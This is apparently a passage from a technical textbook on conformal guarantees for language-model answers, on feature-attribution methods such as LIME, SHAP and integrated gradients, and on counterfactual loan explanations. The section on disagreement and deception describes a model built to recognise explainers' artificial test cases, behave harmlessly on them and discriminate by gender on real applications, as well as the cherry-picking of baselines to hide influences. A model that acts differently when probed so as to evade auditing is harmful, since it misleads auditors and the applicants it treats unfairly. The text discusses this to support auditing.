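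To find the threshold, the developer marks every claim in a set of calibration answers as true or false. For each answer, she records the highest score given to a false claim, or 0 if every claim was true. Deleting every claim with that score or lower would leave the answer free of errors. With nine calibration answers, the recorded scores might be 0, 0, .15, .25, .30, .40, .50, .60 and .85, from lowest to highest. For an 80% target, she sets the threshold at the eighth score, .60, because ⌈(9 + 1) × 0.8⌉ = 8. The usual conformal argument then applies to the highest-scoring false claim in a new answer.

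Stricter targets shorten the same five-claim answer:

| Target | Rank | Threshold | Claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | .30 | 4 |
| 80% | 8 | .60 | 3 |
| 90% | 9 | .85 | 2 |
| 95% | 10 | None available | 0 |

A 95% target requires a tenth calibration score, so with only nine calibration answers the method deletes every claim. The resulting empty answer satisfies the guarantee because it contains no false claims.

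Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 hand-marked answers from each of three datasets. About a quarter of the biographies GPT-4 wrote were free of errors, and deleting about half of the claims raised this share to about 80%. Removing a quarter of the claims raised the share of error-free answers by about 15 percentage points on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, and removing a tenth raised it by about as much on mathematics problems. The share of error-free answers had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across random splits of this small sample.

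Requiring a 90% probability that an answer is free of errors can remove most of its claims. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) applied this target to GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to medical questions, and only 24% of the claims remained on average. A learned combination of four scores raised this to 39%. For a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, the 90% target removed nearly the whole answer, while a 63% target kept almost all of it. Cherian and colleagues therefore let the target vary, using a program that predicts how far to lower it to keep at least 70% of the claims and reports the lowered target to the user. The reported targets ranged from 50% to 85% and closely matched how often the answers were free of errors.

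Deleting claims can also break an argument. If the program removes the third step of a calculation, the fourth may be true but no longer follow from the remaining steps. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) describes an earlier remedy that keeps a claim only if the claims it depends on are also kept. This remedy requires a correct map of the dependencies, which may not be available.

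### Answering only above a threshold

A system can also leave the answer unchanged and decide whether to give it. Suppose a vendor guarantees that the system answers wrongly on at most 5% of all questions. If it answers 20 out of 100 questions and gets 5 wrong, it meets the guarantee, yet a quarter of its answers are wrong. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, make this objection to a method by Yadkori and colleagues and aim instead to bound the error rate among the answers given.

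Their system answers when an uncertainty score is below a calibrated threshold. Choosing the threshold by rank, as in split conformal prediction, guarantees that the system answers at least a share $1-\alpha$ of questions. To bound how often those answers are right, they use

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{right} \mid \text{answered}) \;\ge\; \frac{1-\beta}{1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}}\cdot\frac{c}{n},$$

where $c$ of the $n$ calibration answers are right and $1-\beta$ is a lower bound on the share of right answers that pass the threshold. For example, suppose 60 of 99 calibration answers are right and the threshold lets through 50, of which 45 are right. Then $1-\beta$ is 45/61, or 0.738, and the bound is (0.738/0.51) × (60/99), or about 88%.

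However, the formula treats the model's accuracy on the calibration questions, 60 out of 99, as its true accuracy. That figure has a standard error of about five percentage points. If the true accuracy were 55%, the formula would give 80% instead of 88%. In tests on six datasets, Xu and colleagues' method had the highest average accuracy among answered questions, at 75.0%.

The binomial test from the sampling method gives a firmer result. The developer fixes a cutoff in advance and grades 100 answers that pass it. If the true error rate were 10% or more, she would find 4 or fewer errors less than 2.5% of the time. Finding only 4 therefore supports a claim that fewer than 10% of the answers that pass the cutoff are wrong, as long as future questions are similar.

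Other guarantees depend on the scores being accurate. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) offers a guarantee for answers that pass a threshold, but its proof assumes that the product of an answer's scores exactly equals the probability that the answer is correct. The proof does not apply if the scores are overconfident.

*LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (Karimi, Meyappan and Samavi, 2026) adjusts the entropy score to detect unreliable agreement among samples. In the paper's illustration, nine of ten samples name Sydney as the capital of Australia and one names Canberra. The entropy is 0.55, just below the cutoff of 0.58, so the system would answer "Sydney". The adjustment raises the entropy to 0.62, so the system abstains. But the adjustment leaves an entropy of 0 unchanged, so the system still misses an error that all ten samples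 repeat.

### When the right answer never appears

A program that chooses among samples cannot return an answer the model never produced. Azizi (2026), in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, drew 50 answers to each question and set a 90% coverage target. With Qwen3-8B, the prediction sets covered the right answer for 81.1% of TriviaQA questions and only 36.7% of SimpleQA questions. The right answer appeared among the samples for these same shares of questions, so no threshold could have raised coverage. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, helped little, producing a matching answer for 36.6% of all SimpleQA questions.

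If no cutoffs reach the target within 20 samples, Quach and colleagues' procedure reports that it found none. Azizi instead trained a classifier to predict from the question alone whether the right answer would appear. Coverage averaged 65% overall and 74% on the questions the classifier selected, still well short of 90%.

Azizi also tried adding "I don't know" to a set when a detector predicted that the right answer was missing. Coverage then averaged 92.4%, counting "I don't know" as a success whenever the right answer was missing. The detector added it to 46% of the sets, but the right answer was missing from only about 57% of those. A buyer who sees only the 92.4% would badly overestimate how often the system supplies the right answer.

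### Rare topics, new questions and new wordings

Like other conformal guarantees, these hold on average and can fail for particular topics. Cherian and colleagues generated biographies of 8,516 people on Wikipedia and grouped them by page views. With a single threshold, biographies of the less viewed people, who were probably rare in the training data, were substantially less reliable. Letting the threshold depend on page views brought each group's error rate close to the target, and the program kept more claims about famous people and fewer about obscure ones. The experiment counted a biography with up to three false claims as a success, because the scores were too weak to meet a stricter standard without removing most of the text.

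Quach and colleagues exclude dialogues in which each prompt depends on the previous one, because their proof holds only for independent prompts. When new questions merely differ from the calibration set, a developer can weight the calibration questions as described earlier, if enough of them resemble the new ones.

To detect questions that don't belong with the calibration set, *SConU* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the model's uncertainty on a new question is unusual compared with its uncertainty on the calibration questions. In a basic test of this kind, if only 2 of 99 calibration questions had uncertainty at least as high as the new one, the p-value is 3/100, and the system could refuse to apply its guarantee. The test would miss a question from an unfamiliar field if the model were confidently wrong about it.

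Xin, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, point out that rewording a question, for example from "What is the capital of France?" to "Which city serves as France's capital?", can change the prediction set. They average each option's score over several paraphrases. They tested this on seven multiple-choice benchmarks, but not on free-text answers. Coverage generally stayed near the target, even when they reworded only the test questions. At best, the sets were a quarter to half the size of those based on the model's raw probabilities, but most of that reduction came from a small classifier trained on the model's internal values.

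### Errors by the judge

The guarantee depends on a person or program correctly judging which calibration answers are right. In the deletion example, suppose the judge misses the false claim scored .85, and the next false claim in that answer scores .35. The 90% threshold then drops from .85 to .60, and the program keeps a third claim that it should have deleted. More generally, if a system guarantees that the judge would accept 90% of its answers, and the judge wrongly accepts an answer to 5% of all questions, as few as 85% of the answers may be right.

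Quach and colleagues prove that their guarantee still holds if the judge is too strict, for example if it accepts only exact matches with the reference answer. Rejecting good answers only makes the sets larger than necessary. A judge that is too lenient can make the sets too small, so the guarantee may fail. Karimi and colleagues count a response as correct if its embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, is close enough to that of the reference answer. This rule may accept "The museum is open on Mondays" as a match for "The museum is closed on Mondays", since the sentences differ by one word. Azizi combined word overlap with embedding similarity, then rechecked answers that this rule had rejected but did not validate all those it had accepted.

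Cherian and colleagues' medical results have a similar weakness. GPT-3.5-Turbo both wrote the answers and judged whether a reference answer supported each claim, and a language model had written some of the reference answers. Human judges can also make mistakes. Mohri and Hashimoto found extensive errors in crowd workers' labels from earlier studies and labeled their own data instead.

### What to ask a vendor

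A buyer should first establish what the advertised percentage refers to, and then ask for the figure that would reveal an empty promise.

| What "90%" refers to | What can still happen | Figure to request |
|---|---|---|
| The set contains an acceptable answer | Most answers in the set are wrong | Average number of answers per set |
| The remaining text has no false claims | Little or no text remains | Share of claims kept and share of empty answers |
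| An answer is right when the system gives one | The system rarely answers | Share of questions answered |
| The system answers at most 10% of all questions wrongly | Many of the answers given are wrong | Error rate among answers given |

She should also ask where the calibration questions came from, who marked the answers, how many errors an answer could contain and still count as correct, and whether the vendor has recalibrated since it last changed the system. If her users ask about rare diseases or small companies, she needs results for those topics.

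She can check the vendor's figure by having an expert mark 100 randomly chosen answers that the system gave to her own users. If the true error rate were 10%, the expert would find 16 or more errors less than 5% of the time, so a result that high is good reason to reject the vendor's claim.

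## Attributing a prediction to its input features

Attributions explain why a model produced an output, whereas a stated confidence or a coverage guarantee only helps a user decide how far to trust it. Loan Model B is an easy case because it uses only the level of debt, so the whole 18-point gap between the applicant's risk and the average is attributed to her debts. When features interact, there are several reasonable ways to divide such a gap, and the three best-known methods can produce three different results.

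### How the three methods work

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. The program makes thousands of altered copies of an input, for example by deleting random words from an email, and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a simple linear model $g$ to the results by minimising

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

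Here $f$ is the original model, $x$ is the input, $z$ is an altered copy of the input, and $z'$ is a list of ones and zeros that shows which parts of the input the copy keeps. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as the distance $D(x,z)$ grows, so the copies closest to $x$ count most. The coefficients of $g$ are the attributions.

The user chooses what counts as a part (a word, or a patch of an image), the number of copies, the number of parts that $g$ may use, and the width $\sigma$, which sets how close a copy must be to count. In 2016, explaining one prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop with 5,000 copies. Explaining one from a large image network took about ten minutes.

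LIME can reveal faults that are not apparent from a model's accuracy. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism and correctly classified 94% of held-out messages. The explanation of one message showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism group.

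Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payment among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the method SHAP on them. The program starts from a baseline output, reveals the features one at a time and records how much each one changes the output. The changes can depend on the order, so it averages over all possible orders. If $v(S)$ is the output when the program has revealed only the features in the set $S$, then feature $i$ of $M$ gets

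$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

These values add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline. Lundberg and Lee prove that, for a fixed $v$, this is the only additive method that has this property, assigns zero to missing features, and never lowers a feature's attribution when a change to the model increases that feature's contribution.

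The exact calculation requires a lot of computation. With 20 features there are 1,048,576 sets, and the model may have to run many times on each. *Kernel SHAP* therefore samples some of the sets and estimates the values with a weighted regression much like LIME's. For a linear model with independent features, the attribution of feature $i$ can be calculated directly as $w_i(x_i - \bar x_i)$, where $w_i$ is the feature's weight and $\bar x_i$ is its average. The user chooses which cases supply the baseline, how to fill in the unrevealed features, and how many sets to sample.

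*Integrated gradients* require a model with a gradient, such as a neural network. A gradient measures how fast the output changes when a feature changes slightly, and on its own it can miss an important feature. Suppose a credit score rises with income up to $50,000 and is flat after that. For somebody who earns $80,000 the gradient is zero, although her income produced much of her score. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solve this by adding up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

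$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

These attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. In practice, the program replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points, and the number of gradient calculations doesn't grow with the number of features. The user chooses the baseline and the number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind that meets certain conditions. Other researchers later found counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four new sets of conditions that, within a class of methods, only integrated gradients meets.

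### Three answers for one borrower

Suppose a model sets a borrower's risk of default, in percent, at

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 60\,x_1 x_2^2,$$

where $x_1$ is the share of her credit limit that she uses and $x_2$ is the share of last year's payments that she made late. This borrower uses her whole limit and always paid late, so both features are 1 and her risk is 60%. The baseline is a borrower with an unused card and no late payments, whose risk is 0.

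A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over the two possible orders. If the program reveals card use first, the risk stays at 0, and late payments then add all 60 points. If it reveals late payments first, they add nothing, and card use then adds 60. Each feature therefore gets 30 points.

For integrated gradients, both features equal $\alpha$ along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The gradient is $60\alpha^2$ for card use and $120\alpha^2$ for late payments, so the attributions are

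$$\int_0^1 60\alpha^2\,d\alpha = 20 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \int_0^1 120\alpha^2\,d\alpha = 40 .$$

Late payments get a larger attribution because the model squares them. The attributions should add up to 60, which provides a check on the arithmetic. A sum over 20 evenly spaced points ending at (1, 1) gives 21.5 and 43.1, for a total of 64.6. With 300 points, the total is 60.3.

A linear fit to cases very close to the borrower has slopes that approach 60 for card use and 120 for late payments. Lowering her late payments from 1 to 0.99 would reduce her risk by about 1.2 points, twice as much as the same change in card use. A wider fit that weights all cases with both features between 0 and 1 equally has slopes of 20 for card use and 30 for late payments. LIME's standard version doesn't compute exactly these slopes, because it sorts numerical features into quartiles. *From Model Explanation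 to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains that LIME's coefficients don't generally equal the gradient.

| Method | Card use | Late payments | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 30 points | 30 points | How much does each feature add, on average, when the features switch to her values one at a time? |
| Integrated gradients | 20 points | 40 points | How much does each feature add when all of them move to her values together? |
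| Very local linear fit | 60 per unit | 120 per unit | How fast would the risk change if she changed one feature slightly? |

All the numbers in the table are correct, so such a disagreement doesn't necessarily indicate a bug. There also isn't always a neutral way to choose between conflicting attributions. For a model that returns the smaller of two features, with an input of (1, 3) and a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients give all the credit to the feature with the value 1, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

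The attribution depends on the baseline as much as on the method. If we instead compare the borrower with another who also paid late every time but never used her own card, the baseline is (0, 1) and its risk is again 0. Shapley values and integrated gradients now both give all 60 points to card use and none to late payments, because the two borrowers paid equally late. Late payments still affect the first borrower's risk, which would have fallen from 60% to 48.6% if she had made one payment in ten on time. The local fit uses no baseline, so its slopes stay the same.

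For images, developers often use a black picture as the baseline. Integrated gradients then give every black pixel an attribution of zero, even if those pixels form the object the network recognised. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) recommends the model's average output over a single reference input because the choice of input can be arbitrary. Someone refused a loan may find a different comparison more useful, such as the average of the borrowers the bank approved.

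### Correlated features

To calculate $v(S)$, a program has to fill in values for the features outside $S$. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists three common ways to do this. The program can draw the missing values independently of the known ones, draw values that tend to occur with the known ones, or use a graph of which features cause which.

Drawing some features' values without regard to the others creates impossible cases, such as a £200,000 loan with a monthly repayment of £40. The training data contain no such cases, so the model's output for them may be arbitrary, yet the attribution depends on that output. As an extreme example, suppose a credit file records the same income in two columns, $x_1$ and $x_2$. One model returns $x_1$ and another returns $11x_1 - 10x_2$. They make the same prediction for every real person because the columns always match. But for somebody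 whose income is one unit above the average, the attributions to the two columns are 1 and 0 under the first model and 11 and −10 under the second.

Drawing values that accompany the known ones avoids impossible cases but can credit features that the model never used. Model B ignores the repayment record. However, 500 of the 600 borrowers with clean records have low debts, so learning that the applicant's record is clean lowers her expected prediction from 22% to 15%. The Shapley values become

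$$\phi_{\text{record}} = \tfrac12\bigl[(15-22)+(40-40)\bigr] = -3.5, \qquad \phi_{\text{debts}} = \tfrac12\bigl[(40-22)+(40-15)\bigr] = 21.5 .$$

An applicant who wants to know what the model used should get 0 and 18, the result of filling in the features independently. The values −3.5 and 21.5 describe what each feature reveals about the prediction, including through its correlation with other features. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP in this conditional way but also approximate it by assuming that features are independent, so readers can't tell from the name alone which calculation a program performed. The conditional version is also harder to estimate, and *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) found it highly sensitive to sparse data.

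In *Explainability in machine learning* (June 2026), Cickovic and Serafino of the Bank of England measured how much correlation between features affects the results. They generated datasets with 50,000 rows and 50 features, in which the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise. They trained four kinds of model, ranked the features with LIME, SHAP and two other methods, and compared each ranking with the true weights. They repeated this 500 times. With independent features, the rank correlation was close to 1. With correlated features, the median rank correlation typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and in some runs it was negative. The correlations between features were mostly mild, with a median size of about 0.20.

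These figures show that attributions can be a poor guide to what drives an outcome in the data. They are weaker evidence about how well attributions describe a model. If a random forest relied on a proxy for the true cause, a faithful explanation would rank the proxy highly, and this test would count that as a mistake. Researchers often ignore this distinction. Ragodos and colleagues examined 150 business papers that used SHAP or LIME and found that 42% used the attributions to draw conclusions about the data.

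SHAP can mislead such readers even when the features are independent. In a linear model where income lowers risk, the formula $w_i(x_i - \bar x_i)$ gives a below-average income a positive attribution, so a reader could wrongly conclude that income raises risk. Dividing each attribution by the feature's distance from its average reduces the problem, but Ragodos and colleagues found that no remedy removed it entirely.

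Cickovic and Serafino recommend sorting correlated features into groups, such as credit behaviour or demographics, and reporting one attribution per group. In the example with two income columns, the group's attribution is 1 under both models, since 11 − 10 = 1. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) supports this by proving that ordinary attributions can fail for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, while attributions to groups can succeed. When many correlations overlap, though, the groups may be hard to separate.

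### Disagreement and deception

In 2022, Krishna and colleagues documented that popular methods often disagree about the same prediction, and called this the disagreement problem. The three answers for one borrower show that this can happen even when every method works as intended. The disagreement still lets an explainer choose a convenient answer. A lender that wanted to hide its reliance on late payments could pick the baseline (0, 1) and truthfully report an attribution of zero. Explainers therefore need to state their method and baseline, and an auditor should fix both before seeing the results.

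A dishonest developer can also build the model itself to produce misleading attributions, as Slack and colleagues demonstrated in 2020. LIME and SHAP test a model on artificial cases, many of which look unlike real ones. A model can learn to recognise these cases and apply a harmless rule to them, while it discriminates by gender on real applications. The attributions would then show little influence of gender. Attributions therefore can't rule out discrimination when a developer has a reason to hide it, but these attacks don't show that attributions are misleading for models built honestly. An auditor can make the attack harder by testing the model on realistic applications that differ only in gender.

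### What the impossibility theorems prove

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether an attribution can reveal how a model would respond to a changed input. It studies methods that are *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of its features, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions.

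A feature's attribution doesn't show how the prediction would change if the feature changed. Suppose a model predicts default from card debt alone, with an average risk of 22%, and gives 27% to a borrower who owes $10,000. Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the difference between the prediction and the average, so card debt, the only feature, gets all 5 points. If she paid off $1,000, the model might lower her risk to 25% or raise it to 29%, and the attribution for the original prediction would be 5 points in either case.

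Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the possible models include simple functions made of straight pieces, as neural networks do. Any test that relies only on a complete and linear attribution then satisfies

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Here sensitivity is the worst-case probability that the test correctly identifies a feature that matters, and specificity is the worst-case probability that it correctly identifies one that doesn't. A test with a sensitivity of 80% can have a specificity of at most 20%. Randomly guessing "it matters" 80% of the time, without using the model, does equally well.

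The theorem concerns the worst case, and training might seldom produce such models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but on images no method did much better than guessing. Both questions concern small changes to the input, whose effects Shapley values don't measure. The results are therefore a reason not to use SHAP to predict those effects, but they don't show that it divides the model's prediction incorrectly among the features.

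The direct alternative is to change the feature and run the model again. Suppose the output cannot change faster than the feature. If the output changes by more than 1% somewhere within 5% of the feature's current value, five random trials in that range have over a 90% chance of finding such a change. For ten features that may act together, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that roughly 20,000 trials are needed. Searching for the smallest change that reverses a decision produces a counterfactual explanation.

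Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask what an explanation adds to a user's knowledge of the model. They begin with every model that the user considers possible. Seeing the prediction rules out some of them and leaves a set $\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}$. Seeing the explanation as well leaves a smaller set $\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}$. They call the explanation informative if

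$$R_n(\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}) < R_n(\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}), \qquad R_n(\mathcal F) = \mathbb E\,\sup_{f \in \mathcal F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i f(x_i),$$

where each $\sigma_i$ is +1 or −1 at random. $R_n$ measures how well a set of models can fit random labels. An explanation that rules out only a few odd models leaves it unchanged.

By this standard, a gradient is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, because such a function can bend sharply near the input to produce any gradient there without changing its behavior elsewhere. The gradient becomes informative if the user knows that the model's gradients are limited in size and change slowly. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but becomes informative, given enough points, if their depth is limited. Günther and colleagues conclude that developers should either disclose such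 limits on the model or state how far from the input an explanation stays nearly the same. They doubt that current methods would satisfy Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which establishes a right to an explanation.

Günther and colleagues define "informative" narrowly. For models that add up a separate function of each feature, SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly. They show that it is still uninformative by their definition if those functions are trees of unlimited depth, because the contributions for one person reveal nothing about how the model behaves on other inputs. That is a serious limitation for an auditor who wants to know how a model treats people in general, but an applicant who suspects that a stranger's debts are in her file can still use the correct attribution for her own case. Günther and colleagues reply that explanations are very hard to judge in isolation, since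 the methods that produce them query the model on other cases. Their definition also doesn't measure how much an explanation reveals, so an "informative" one may still be of little use.

### Models that need no separate explanation

A developer who finds explanations of complex models hard to trust could instead use a model that people can read directly. Rudin (2019) argued that people should use such models for high-stakes decisions instead of relying on post-hoc explanations. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) gives a logical version of this argument. If a simple explanation matched a complex model completely, it could replace the model. Otherwise, the explanation is unfaithful somewhere, and the user may not know where.

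This argument sets too high a standard, because an explanation can be incomplete and still accurate in what it covers. "Your debts added 18 points" is a correct statement about one prediction by Model B, although nobody could rebuild the model from it. But the practical case for readable models is strong. The bank could replace Models A and B with the default rates of the four groups of borrowers, and anybody could then look up why the applicant's risk is 25%. Additive models extend this to more features, and a loan officer can inspect the curve for each one.

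Ribeiro and colleagues point out that nobody can follow even a linear model when hundreds of features matter, and models for images and text are usually far more complex. For tabular data, Ragodos and colleagues note that recent interpretable models can match the accuracy of opaque ones. A lender can check this on its own data by training both kinds of model and comparing their Brier scores on the test set. If the difference is small, using the interpretable model also avoids most of the problems with baselines and filling in.

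### Testing an attribution

A developer who needs a complex model can run four tests before showing its attributions to anyone.

| Test | Procedure | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised weights | Replace the network's trained weights with random numbers and explain the same input again | The attributions hardly change |
| Deletion and insertion | Remove features in order of attribution, or add them to a blank input in that order | The output changes no faster than with a random order |
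| Repeated runs | Explain the same input with different random seeds | The leading features change |
| Planted ground truth | Explain a model whose use of its features is already known | The attributions miss the features it uses |

A 2018 paper by Adebayo and colleagues on image explanations made the test with randomised weights well known. If an explanation highlights the outline of a bird, and the same outline appears after the weights are randomised, the explanation reflects the photograph and not what the network learned, however convincing it looks. Passing the test shows only that the attributions depend on the weights, and they could still be wrong.

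Deletion is popular because it needs no known answer, but it has the same weakness as SHAP. An image with its most important pixels blanked out may be unlike anything in the training data, and the output may fall for that reason alone. Sundararajan and colleagues couldn't find an empirical test that separated such artefacts from faults in the model or the attribution method, so they relied on mathematical conditions instead. Deletion also can't be used to choose between the two divisions of the borrower's risk, 20 and 40 or 30 and 30, because setting either card use or late payments to zero brings the risk to 0.

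Planted ground truth gives the clearest result if the developer plants it in the model. For instance, she could add a small stamp to every scan of a diseased lung, train a network on the scans, and then move the stamp to healthy scans to confirm that the predictions follow it. An attribution method that doesn't highlight the stamp has failed. Cickovic and Serafino planted their ground truth in the data, so a low score could come from the model or from the explanation. A method that passes on a planted case could still fail on a more complex model, so the test is better for rejecting methods than for approving them.

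### Error bars on attributions

Programs often print attributions without a margin of error, although most attributions are estimates from random samples. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that fitting a LIME explanation introduces its own uncertainty. For Shapley values, a developer can measure the sampling error by drawing random orders of the features. In the example with late payments, each order gives card use either 0 or 60 points, so the standard error is 3 points for an average of 100 random orders and 0.3 points for an average of 10,000.

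BayesSHAP produces a range for each attribution from a single run. It fits Kernel SHAP's regression with Bayesian methods, so each attribution has a posterior distribution, and the developer can keep sampling until the range is narrow enough. However, this range covers only the error from limited sampling. With enough samples, it would converge to 30 for one baseline and 60 for the other, and neither range would show that the attribution depends on the choice of baseline.

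The choice of model can matter even more. The table gives the Shapley values for the applicant with a clean record and high debts under three models of the same 1,000 loans. All three models have an average prediction of 22%, and the calculation fills in features independently.

| Model | Her risk | High debts | Clean record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 0 | −12 points |
| Model B | 40% | +18 points | 0 |
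| Observed rate of each group | 25% | +10.9 points | −7.9 points |

Models A and B are equally accurate, but their attributions differ for both features. In both models, high debts never lower the risk and a clean record never raises it, and the bank could report this with more confidence. Averaging the attributions of Models A and B gives +9 and −6, fairly close to those of the more accurate model with four rates. Ragodos and colleagues likewise found that averaging over several accurate models was a promising way to bring explanations closer to the data, while combining SHAP and LIME for one model didn't help.

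Somebody who wants to contest a decision needs the attribution from the model used to make it, rather than an average. If the bank used Model B to refuse the applicant, it should give her Model B's attribution of 18 points. The range from 0 to 18 is also useful because it shows her how much that explanation depends on the bank's choice of model.

### Attributing the uncertainty itself

Shapley values can also divide the uncertainty of a prediction among its input features. The program replaces the model's output with the entropy of its predicted probabilities and otherwise follows the same procedure. With an ensemble, it can use the epistemic part of the entropy, which measures disagreement among the members. The next table shows this division for the same applicant, with Models A and B as a two-member ensemble.

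| Quantity | Average borrower | Applicant | High debts | Clean record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of default | 22% | 25% | +9 points | −6 points |
| Total entropy | 0.688 bits | 0.811 bits | +0.196 | −0.073 |
| Epistemic part | 0.018 bits | 0.091 bits | +0.046 | +0.027 |

The clean record lowers both the applicant's risk and the total entropy but increases the disagreement between the models. The models agree about borrowers with clean records and low debts, and about those with missed payments and high debts. They disagree only about borrowers with clean records and high debts, or with missed payments and low debts. The bank would therefore learn most from more data on these borrowers, which it could not have seen from the attribution of the risk alone.

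A feature can also raise the estimated risk while reducing the uncertainty. If a recorded bankruptcy moves the estimate from 50% to 95%, it adds 45 percentage points to the risk and removes 0.71 bits of entropy. A loan officer who saw only the risk attribution might wrongly conclude that the bankruptcy made the prediction less certain.

Attributions of uncertainty, like other attributions, depend on the choice of baseline and on how removed features are filled in. They also depend on whether the model's uncertainty is realistic. If all members of an ensemble make the same error, that error produces no disagreement to attribute to the features. Developers should therefore check the model's calibration on held-out cases before explaining where its uncertainty comes from.

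## Finding what would have changed a decision

A rejected applicant who wants to know what would have got her the loan needs a counterfactual explanation instead of an attribution. To find one, a program searches for the smallest change to her file that would make the model approve the loan. When a lender offers the result as advice for her next application, researchers call it *recourse*.

### The search

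Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, wrote the search as an optimisation:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2 + d(x,x'), \qquad d(x,x') = \sum_k \frac{|x'_k-x_k|}{\text{MAD}_k} .$$

Here $x$ is the real file, $x'$ the altered one, $f(x')$ the model's output for it, and $y'$ the output the applicant needs. The first term penalises missing the target, and the second penalises large changes. MAD, the median absolute deviation, measures how much a feature typically varies between people.

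Suppose a bank calculates a score as

$$s = 0.5 \times \text{income} - 2 \times \text{card balance} + 1 \times \text{years of credit history},$$

with money in thousands of dollars, and approves anyone who scores at least 20. An applicant earns $50,000, owes $9,000 on her cards and has a five-year credit history. Her score is 25 − 18 + 5 = 12, so she needs another 8 points.

| Change that adds 8 points | Distance in raw units | MAD of the feature | Distance in MADs |
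|---|---|---|---|
| Pay off $4,000 of card debt | 4 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Earn $16,000 more | 16 | 20 | 0.8 |
| Wait eight years | 8 | 4 | 2.0 |

If the program measures distance in raw units, the smallest change it finds is for her to pay off $4,000. With Wachter and colleagues' scaling, it is for her to earn $16,000 more, because incomes vary more between borrowers than card balances do. Squaring the scaled distances would spread the change over all three features, so that she would earn about $12,100 more, pay off about $500 and wait a year. None of these distances measures how hard a change is for her, and she could pay off the $4,000 right away if she has that much in savings.

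The result also depends on the weight $\lambda$. The search would stop at a raise of $15,000 when $\lambda = 0.1$, half a point short of approval, and at $15,900 when $\lambda = 1$. The program therefore increases $\lambda$ until the altered file's score is close enough to the target.

Later methods let a developer restrict the changes considered, for example by ruling out changes to the applicant's age or allowing her credit history only to lengthen. Mothilal and colleagues' DiCE (2020) returns several answers and favors sets whose answers differ, so one might change her debts and another her income. Causal methods also account for how changing one feature affects others. If every extra $10,000 of income led her to pay off $1,000 of card debt, each $10,000 would add 7 points instead of 5, and a raise of about $11,400 would be enough.

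### Impossible files and unchanged risks

A search that treats features separately can describe a person who couldn't exist. If the applicant is 24, adding eight years of credit history without changing her age means she started borrowing at 11. In a photograph, the same kind of search can find a change that is too small to see but still changes the classifier's label. A developer can check how far each altered file is from the nearest real one, or offer only the files of real approved borrowers as counterfactuals. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) instead trains the model so that its counterfactuals are more plausible and respect limits on what people can change.

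A plausible change can still alter the applicant's score without altering her risk of default. She could pay off $4,000 of card debt with a loan from her brother that doesn't appear in her credit file. Her score would reach 20, although she would owe as much as before. In 2023, König and colleagues proposed recommending changes that improve the real outcome as well as the model's output. That requires knowledge of what causes people to default, which a predictive model doesn't provide.

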